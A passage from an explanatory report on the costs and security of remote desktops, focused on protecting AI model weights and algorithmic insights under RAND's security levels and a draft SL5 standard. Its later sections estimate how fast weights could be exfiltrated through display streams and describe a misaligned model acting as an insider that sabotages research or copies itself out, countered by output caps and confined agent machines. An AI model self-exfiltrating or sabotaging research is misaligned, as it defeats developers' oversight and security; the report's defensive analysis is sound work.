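| Remote access, storage and logs | $30,000 | $15,000 |
| Support staff at $120,000 each, 1.5 people or one | $180,000 | $120,000 |
| **Total** | **$526,400** | **$283,000** |

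The hosted desktops cost about $2,600 per user a year, compared with about $1,400 for laptops. Cheaper devices offset only part of the difference. If everyone used a personal device instead, the company would save at most $30,000, about 6% of the hosted budget, which is a small saving for the extra risk.

Graphics processors are the easiest cost to underestimate. The table is based on $2 an hour for eight hours a day on 220 working days, or $3,520 per person. If the machines run continuously all year, the cost for 20 people rises from $70,400 to about $350,000. Automatic shutdown is therefore essential, although people who run long calculations overnight will need exceptions. For constant use, buying the hardware may be cheaper than renting it.

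Support is the other uncertain item. In a survey by Parallels (2025), 68% of respondents named IT staff time among the greatest hidden costs of their hosted desktops, and 33% named helpdesk requests. The share naming staff time was 77% among Americans but only 23% among Germans. Most respondents spent between one and ten hours a week managing virtual desktops, according to Channel Insider. The example allows more time because a secure system also needs urgent patches, regular leak tests and someone to answer alerts.

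The largest cost doesn't appear in the table. Suppose the hosted desktop costs each person ten minutes a day through delay, slow logins and blocked copying:

10 minutes × 220 days × 200 people = 440,000 minutes, or about 7,300 hours.

At $60 an hour, including taxes and benefits, that time is worth about $440,000 a year, much more than the $243,400 difference between the two budgets. Ten minutes is an assumption, but it is plausible given the pointing experiment and the time people spend retyping things. Not all of this time is lost, because people may read a message while they wait. But frequent interruptions could also waste more time than the delays themselves.

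One minute of every user's day is worth about $44,000 a year to this company. A faster desktop that costs an extra $10 per user per month, or $24,000 a year in total, therefore pays for itself if it saves each user 33 seconds a day. Choosing the smallest desktop to reduce the hosting bill often costs more in lost working time than it saves.

Hosting fewer people saves even more. If only 60 of the 200 need the sensitive files, the lost time falls to 2,200 hours, worth $132,000. The other 140 can keep working on their laptops, even when the hosted system is down. Some support and security costs are fixed, so the cost per hosted user will rise, but the total should still be much lower.

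Some studies reach more favorable conclusions. Forrester's *The Total Economic Impact™ Of Citrix DaaS* (2026) credits Citrix's hosted service with higher productivity and lower infrastructure costs. Citrix commissioned the study, so a buyer should check what the customers in it used before switching. Replacing an old, slow virtual desktop system can save money even if laptops would have been cheaper.

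Neither budget includes the cost of a data breach. On these figures, including lost time, hosting costs the company about $683,000 more a year. If hosting would cut the yearly chance of a $20 million breach from 5% to 1%, it would save an average of $800,000 a year and be worth the money. If a breach would cost $2 million, the same reduction in risk would save an average of only $80,000 a year, and the company would do better to keep most people on laptops.

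### Compared with an isolated room

For the most sensitive files, the alternative to a hosted desktop may be a guarded room with air-gapped computers. For intelligence material, the US government uses sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), which have controlled entry and are built to make eavesdropping difficult.

Costs vary widely with the building and the required standard. Suppose a 1,500-square-foot room for 20 people costs $800 a square foot to build. Construction would cost $1.2 million, or $120,000 a year over ten years. Guards, inspections and maintenance might add $100,000 a year. The room would then cost $11,000 a year per desk, before computers and support. That is more than four times the total cost of a hosted desktop in the earlier example.

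It also takes more of people's time, especially if they need the files only occasionally. If all 200 staff needed protected data for one hour a week, and reaching the room, locking away a phone and returning took 30 minutes, the trips would take 4,400 hours over 44 weeks. With a hosted desktop, a three-minute login each week and delays at the same rate as before would take about 620 hours.

Secure data rooms can also close. According to SSHOC, a European project on access to social science data, the rooms at Germany's GESIS institute and the UK Data Service closed in March 2020 because of the pandemic and could not admit staff or visitors again until early spring 2022. *Home and remote access* (Ritchie, 2024), a review of British data services, recommends home working as the default.

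An isolated room makes more sense when a small team works with the same extremely valuable material all day. Team members enter and leave once a day, and their computers respond without network delay. The room can also use hosted desktops, with thin clients connected to servers in the same building, which keeps files off the desk computers without long-distance delay. The company could then reserve the room's 20 desks for the people who need them and use ordinary remote sessions for less sensitive work.

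## Remote sessions for people who work with model weights

Model weights, like the very large binary file in the earlier examples, are for programs to read, and hardly anyone who works on a model needs to open them. People need to send code and data to a machine that has the weights and see the results. Two complications are that some jobs need almost unlimited freedom to examine the model, and that the researchers who do them also work with techniques that are worth stealing and fit on one screen.

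### Six kinds of work

| Task | Does a person need the weight files? | What has to come out | Cost of a display-only session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | No | Graphs, logs and error messages | Slower coding, little effect once a run starts |
| Fine-tuning | No | Test scores and sample answers | Small, apart from bringing data in |
| Evaluation | Usually not | Answers and scores | Small |
| Interpretability | No, but their programs need to read everything | Charts and selected values | Large |
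| Debugging | Occasionally | Error messages and some memory contents | Large, often during an emergency |
| Serving | No | Answers to customers | Small for staff, none for customers |

Training adjusts the weights step by step until the model predicts its training data well. An engineer writes the code, starts the job and watches graphs for problems. The job regularly saves checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights, in case something crashes. A job that saves a one-terabyte checkpoint every six hours for two months creates 240 copies, none of which anyone needs on a laptop. The display delay in a remote session slows code writing but hardly matters during a run that lasts for weeks.

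Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, such as good answers to medical questions. The engineer brings in the examples and takes out scores, while the new version of the model stays on the server. The weights can usually stay there during evaluation too, which measures what a model can do and how it behaves, because most tests only require the evaluator to ask the model questions and check its answers.

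Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model to learn how it reaches its answers. Their programs read the weights and the intermediate values that the model computes. A model with 100 layers and 10,000 values per layer produces a million values for each word it reads. At two bytes per value, a 1,000-word article yields about 2 gigabytes. With this much data, the analysis has to run beside the model anyway. But researchers explore the results by trying one idea after another and clicking through charts, and a slow display hampers this kind of work the most.

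Debugging is the least predictable task. An engineer may need to find out why one chip in thousands returns wrong numbers, and she can't say in advance what she will have to look at. When a program crashes, it may also write its memory, including part of the weights, to a file. If someone then attaches that file to a support ticket, that part of the weights ends up in a system not designed to protect it.

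Serving means running the finished model for customers. Engineers can install new versions and watch for faults through a display-only session. The customers' connection is harder to protect because it has to stay open to the internet.

### How long a one-terabyte file would take to leave through the screen

At the 2.9 kilobytes a second measured in the earlier Citrix test, stealing a terabyte would take about 11 years, but the worst case is much faster. A 10-megabit-per-second display stream, a little more than full-screen video needs, could carry 1.25 megabytes a second if a thief managed to use all of it.

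A thief may also not need the complete file. Compressed versions of models often work nearly as well, and RAND advises companies to assume that a useful copy is at most a tenth of the full size.

| Route | 1 terabyte | 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Display, at the measured rate | About 11 years | About 13 months |
| One 10-megabit display stream, wholly abused | About 9 days | About 22 hours |
| Twenty such streams | About 11 hours | About 67 minutes |
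| An open 10-gigabit internet connection | About 13 minutes | About 80 seconds |

These figures assume that a terabyte is a trillion bytes, that the transfer never stops or makes an error, and that nobody notices it. The second and third rows also assume that every bit of the stream carries part of the file. The worst-case rate is about 430 times the measured rate, and a skilled thief would probably achieve a rate between the two.

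A screen stream used entirely to steal data would send 4.5 gigabytes an hour, more than sixty times as much as ordinary office work. A company could cap each user's screen data at 1 gigabyte a day, roughly twice what eight hours of office work needs. One account would then take 1,000 days to send a terabyte, and twenty accounts would take 50. At the smaller size of 100 gigabytes, twenty accounts would need only five days, so the cap gives the company time to investigate but doesn't remove the need to. The cap would also interrupt anyone who watches video in the session.

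Nobody can send the weights out through the display unless a program on the session host can read them.

### Stray copies and hardened interfaces

RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels for model weights, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which is meant to stop the most capable governments. Much of its early advice concerns stray copies, because a thief doesn't need to breach a well-guarded server if a researcher has left another copy on a poorly guarded one.

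At SL2, weights must stay on servers, and the company must either prevent uncontrolled copies or search for them regularly. At SL3, the company keeps weights in a few centrally managed places, on machines that aren't also used for less sensitive work. Researchers can't make extra copies for convenience. Anyone who needs a full copy, perhaps for a new data center, must get approval from several people, including a senior executive.

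SL3 also takes away direct access to the files. Even authorized staff must use a hardened interface, which is a restricted way of working with the weights that makes them difficult to copy. RAND suggests three kinds:

1. **A few approved functions.** Staff can send the model text and get an answer, for example, but can't run their own code on the weights. The security team has to think about repeated use, because a function that returns a single weight looks harmless until someone calls it a trillion times.
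2. **Any code, with limited output.** Researchers can upload whatever programs they like, but only a small amount of data can leave.
3. **An isolated room.** Researchers can do anything with the weights on computers that have no outside connection, provided that nobody carries electronic storage in or out.

Popular debugging and interpretability tools fit none of these, because they give the user full access to the weights. A company that adopts SL3 therefore has to rebuild some of its researchers' favorite tools or move that work into the isolated room.

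The second option suits interpretability best, but RAND's example figures for it conflict. RAND suggests letting out less than 1% of the weights' size each year, which is under 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. It also suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with a hard limit of perhaps 50 accounts. If all 50 used their full quotas, 600 gigabytes would leave in a year. The quota still works well against a lone dishonest researcher, who would need 83 years to take the whole file, but much less well against an intruder who controls many accounts.

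Fixing the yearly total first and then dividing it would be safer. Ten gigabytes a year among 50 people is about 17 megabytes a month each. That is more than 3,000 screens of plain text, which should be enough for most results if researchers keep their chart files small.

A remote desktop, however, would use up 17 megabytes in only 15 to 20 minutes. The screen image is itself an output, and it uses data very inefficiently. A company that wants a strict cap on what leaves its weight servers therefore can't also run people's desktops on them. The desktops have to run on separate session hosts, where researchers write code and read results. These hosts must exchange only small amounts of data with the weight servers.

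### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 say about access

| Level | Who can reach the weights, and how | Limit on what leaves |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Up to 100 people can run code with limited output, 50 can use the isolated room and 20 can make copies | Applies to the limited-output interface |
| SL4 | Staff send simple requests through special hardware that can't run other programs | Hardware limits everything, to perhaps 5% of the weights' size a year |
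| SL5 | Staff work in person and never alone, except for connections that production can't do without | At most 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network |

For a one-terabyte model, the SL4 limit of 5% a year averages only 1.6 kilobytes a second across all connections. One person working in Word through a remote desktop uses about ten times that. The limit allows about 300 words of text a second, which would be enough for a research group but not for a popular chatbot. RAND says that setting the threshold accurately needs more research.

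For a one-terabyte model, SL5 allows 600 gigabytes a year to leave, twelve times as much as SL4 would. RAND partly makes up for this with stricter handling. Several people must approve each removal, removals should be rare, and the disk or other device may hold at most a hundredth of the weights. Still, a fixed limit in gigabytes protects large models much better than small ones. At 50 gigabytes a month, removing a 20-terabyte model would take 33 years, while removing a one-terabyte model would take only 20 months.

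RAND proposes serving customers at SL5 with sealed, tamper-resistant devices that run a model but can't output its weights. It knew of no such device in 2024.

Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. They also disagreed about output limits, which some called extremely useful and others called ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Both sides may be right about different tasks. A limit barely affects an evaluator who needs only scores, but it can ruin a week's work for an interpretability researcher whose tools were built to copy everything.

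### Weight enclaves in the draft SL5 standard

The draft standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 sets out a network design for SL5. The whole network for the most sensitive models has no connection to the outside world. It contains weight enclaves, isolated sections for the systems that train, run, fine-tune or examine those models. Everything else, including less sensitive models, runs outside the enclaves.

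The draft's hardware cap on outgoing data applies at the edge of each enclave. The draft gives no figure for the cap, which each organization sets according to the size of its models and the attackers it expects. To stay under the cap, an organization can keep systems that use a lot of data inside the enclave, combine results before sending them out, or remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers.

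As acknowledged in the draft, a cap on outgoing data works only if the weights are much larger than the results people need. Someone who used the full capacity of one display stream to copy out a 20-gigabyte model could finish in under four and a half hours. A cap low enough to protect that model might be too low for ordinary work, so small but dangerous models need some other protection.

The draft bans interactive coding inside the enclaves. Staff must test and cryptographically sign every program before it runs there. An interpretability researcher used to trying twenty small changes in an afternoon would have to write each program outside and wait for approval. Researchers could save some of that time by developing methods on a less sensitive model first. Engineers could also get approval for one program with many adjustable settings, although reviewers would then have to check that no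 combination of settings reveals the weights.

Each enclave must be in a single building, and no network may link two enclaves directly. Transfers above the cap must be made on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this could make training one model across several sites infeasible.

Rooms with access to the network may not contain wireless devices, cameras, microphones or video-conferencing equipment. Two authorized people must always be present, and the rooms may not have windows unless safety rules require them. The equipment ban keeps phone cameras out, but researchers have to leave the room to join a video call.

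The network can still include offices in other cities if they meet the same physical standards and two encryption devices from different suppliers protect each link. Researchers in a San Francisco office could use thin clients to work on servers elsewhere, but they couldn't do it from home.

This first draft mainly covers requirements that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Its cap is more convincing than its staff screening, which the drafters doubt can be good enough without government help.

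### Secrets that fit on one screen

A company can lose its lead if its algorithmic insights leak, even if its model weights stay secure. These insights are techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to build, such as a new way to train a model or select its data. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, that they can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of someone's screen. Participants in their workshop said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which underlies most language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

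No output cap that allows people to work would stop short text from leaking. At the measured rate, a 2,000-character note explaining a training method would pass through the display in less than a second, and a colleague could read it in about a minute and remember the main point.

Someone who steals weights can run the model immediately but has only that model. A stolen technique is useless without chips, data and engineers, but a well-equipped rival can apply it to every model it builds afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival two years behind in methods would need about eight times as much computing power to match the leader.

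Their report has a separate set of five levels for insights, and the rules on remote work tighten quickly:

- At level 3, staff can't use personal devices or removable storage for AI research, and the company controls the clipboard and screen capture. A display-only session on a company laptop meets most of this.
- At level 4, staff may work remotely only from approved, fixed locations. The company also bans AI coding assistants that run on outside servers.
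- At level 5, staff can't work on the protected insights remotely at all, and the company may provide housing on site.

A remote desktop does help protect insights by preventing people from taking the full code and documentation, which would be far more useful to a rival than a rough description. But the best protection is to show each secret to fewer people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this compartmentalization and treat it as the main principle for protecting insights. In a hosted environment, each sensitive project can have its own desktops, file store and list of members, so a researcher working on data selection never sees the code for a new chip layout.

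Separating work into compartments is hard because good ideas often come from combining projects. The 20 experts in the study agreed that compartments are essential but disagreed about whether the strictest measures are worth the lost productivity. Those measures are unlikely to be worth it for a technique that rivals will probably discover within months.

### Outside evaluators

AI companies also let outside organizations test their models, partly because a developer may overlook its own mistakes. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report from the British defense think tank RUSI, examine how to do this safely. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project. They use three levels of access:

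| Level | What evaluators can use | Suitable connection |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, with basic documentation | An ordinary programming interface over the internet |
| AL2 | Some internal values, fine-tuning and more documentation | An interface with a few extra functions, or a hosted desktop |
| AL3 | Weights, internal calculations and training data | A hosted environment that nobody can export files from |

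The connections in the last column are suggestions based on the security controls in the report. At AL1, a remote desktop would add cost and delay without protecting much, because the evaluator receives only the model's answers. At AL3, it is very useful. Hurel and colleagues rate reading a model's internals as high risk for both theft and accidental exposure. They consider permission to change the internals the riskiest kind of access, since someone could weaken the model's safeguards or hide harmful behavior in it.

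Meta's experience in 2023 shows why model weights should stay on the developer's servers. Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. If the researchers had worked on Meta's servers, they could still have leaked what they learned, but they would not have had the file to upload.

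Hurel and colleagues recommend logging evaluators' sessions, screening the evaluators, and making their accounts expire automatically. Automatic expiry is easy to neglect because usually nobody has a reason to log in again after an evaluation ends.

Session logs can reveal the evaluators' test questions to the developer, which might then train its next model to do well on them. An independent organization could hold the logs and open them only if there were signs of theft. Evaluators also need their own analysis tools inside the environment, so the developer should check and install these before a short testing period begins.

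RAND advises barring third parties from the weights altogether at SL4, but companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving evaluators sufficient access, including to internal components where appropriate. One compromise is for evaluators to submit code that runs on the weights through a hardened interface and returns only results. They would then have to trust that the developer ran the right code on the right model. A signed record of both would help, but an evaluator who suspects that something is hidden in a model may still need to explore the model freely in a supervised room.

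### AI agents inside the environment

AI agents can write code, run experiments and read the results without a screen. An agent on a server works directly with text and files, so turning off the clipboard or blocking screenshots doesn't restrict it. It also reads much faster than a person. The only useful limits are on which files it can open and what it can send out.

The draft SL5 standard has AI models run their experiments on confined machines with few privileges, outside the weight enclaves. The model's weights stay in the enclave. The model sends instructions to the confined machine, which carries them out and returns the results. If the instructions use too much of the cap on data leaving the enclave, the model can send only a general plan and let a less capable model outside the enclave fill in the details.

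Thiergart and colleagues also treat a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, as a kind of insider that might sabotage research or try to copy itself out. They expect many of the defenses against foreign governments to work against such a model too, but leave specific measures to later versions. A hardware cap is especially valuable against a misaligned model because it doesn't depend on recognizing what the model is trying to do.

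Agents can use up an output limit without bad intent. If 100 agents each write a megabyte of logs an hour, they produce 72 gigabytes a month, more than RAND would let out of an isolated network at SL5. The logs should stay inside, where people can read them, and only short reports should go through an output review.

Each agent needs its own account, with narrower permissions than those of the person who started it. Otherwise, an agent working for a senior researcher could open every project that she can. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal coding assistants with broad access may also reveal one team's secrets to another when answering a question. A company that carefully limits what each employee can access could lose most of the benefit by giving everyone the same assistant.

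Agents could make strict access rules easier to work under. If a researcher can describe an experiment and let an agent write and run it where the data is stored, she types less through a slow display and has less reason to ask for direct access. But someone still has to check the code before it runs in an enclave, and agents can write code much faster than people can review it.

### What the AI companies say they do

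Anthropic announced in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules, that access to model weights required authorization from two people. It had also begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold weights. It called these limits preliminary and said it hoped eventually to make them low enough that a thief would have great difficulty taking the weights undetected. The rules were aimed at criminals and similar groups, and Anthropic didn't claim they would stop sophisticated insiders.

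In 2024, OpenAI said that its research network blocked outgoing connections except to approved destinations, and that several people had to approve access to the storage that held sensitive weights. The company has since added the tighter internal boundaries and the 30-minute alert rule mentioned earlier.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, updated in 2025, matches security to what a model can do. It recommends controls roughly in line with RAND's SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. These recommendations are for models that reach those thresholds, so they give little indication of how many employees can access the weights today.

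Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, contributed to the draft SL5 standard, although the draft says this doesn't mean they endorse all of it.

These accounts all support central control of weights, and two describe existing networks that also restrict what can leave. None gives the size of a cap or the number of people who can read the weights, and an outsider would need both figures to judge the protection. There is a good case for telling at least regulators and outside evaluators, even if companies prefer to keep such details from attackers, because a hardware cap works just as well when an attacker knows its size.

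### Which attackers a remote session can stop

RAND's levels correspond to five kinds of attacker, which it defines by their people, time and money. The judgments in the last two columns assume a display-only session with no stray copies of the weights.

| Attacker | Typical resources | Protection for weights | Protection for insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | Strong | Strong |
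| Lone professional | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Strong if the gateway is up to date | Fairly strong |
| Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million, or one employee | Strong only with a hardened interface and an output cap | Weak against an insider |
| State-backed group | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Useful only outside the protected system | Weak, even from approved locations |
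| A government's top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Unsuitable outside secured buildings | Unsuitable outside secured buildings |

An ordinary hosted environment provides most of the protection needed against the first two types of attacker, because they mainly look for forgotten copies, weak passwords and unpatched machines. A company that still has checkpoints on researchers' laptops would gain more from removing them than from any SL4 measure.

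The remote desktop matters most at the third level. An insider or a criminal with a stolen login can open a desktop and see some code and results, but the weights are on another system that returns only small answers. To steal the weights, the attacker must also defeat that system's hardened interface. Insights have no second barrier because employees have to read them to do their jobs.

A state-backed group could use an unknown flaw in the gateway to take over many desktops at once, as the attacks on NetScaler in September 2026 showed. A company that expects such attackers should assume any desktop may be hostile and let desktops send only simple requests to the weight servers. It can keep remote work for staff who need only code and results for less sensitive models.

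RAND doubted in 2024 that existing products could protect an internet-connected system from the most capable governments, and it considered SL5 out of reach for the time being. The draft standard aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. A company that might need SL5 by then has to start on the buildings and hardware well before it knows whether it will, because it can't add them in a few months as it could a new group of virtual desktops.
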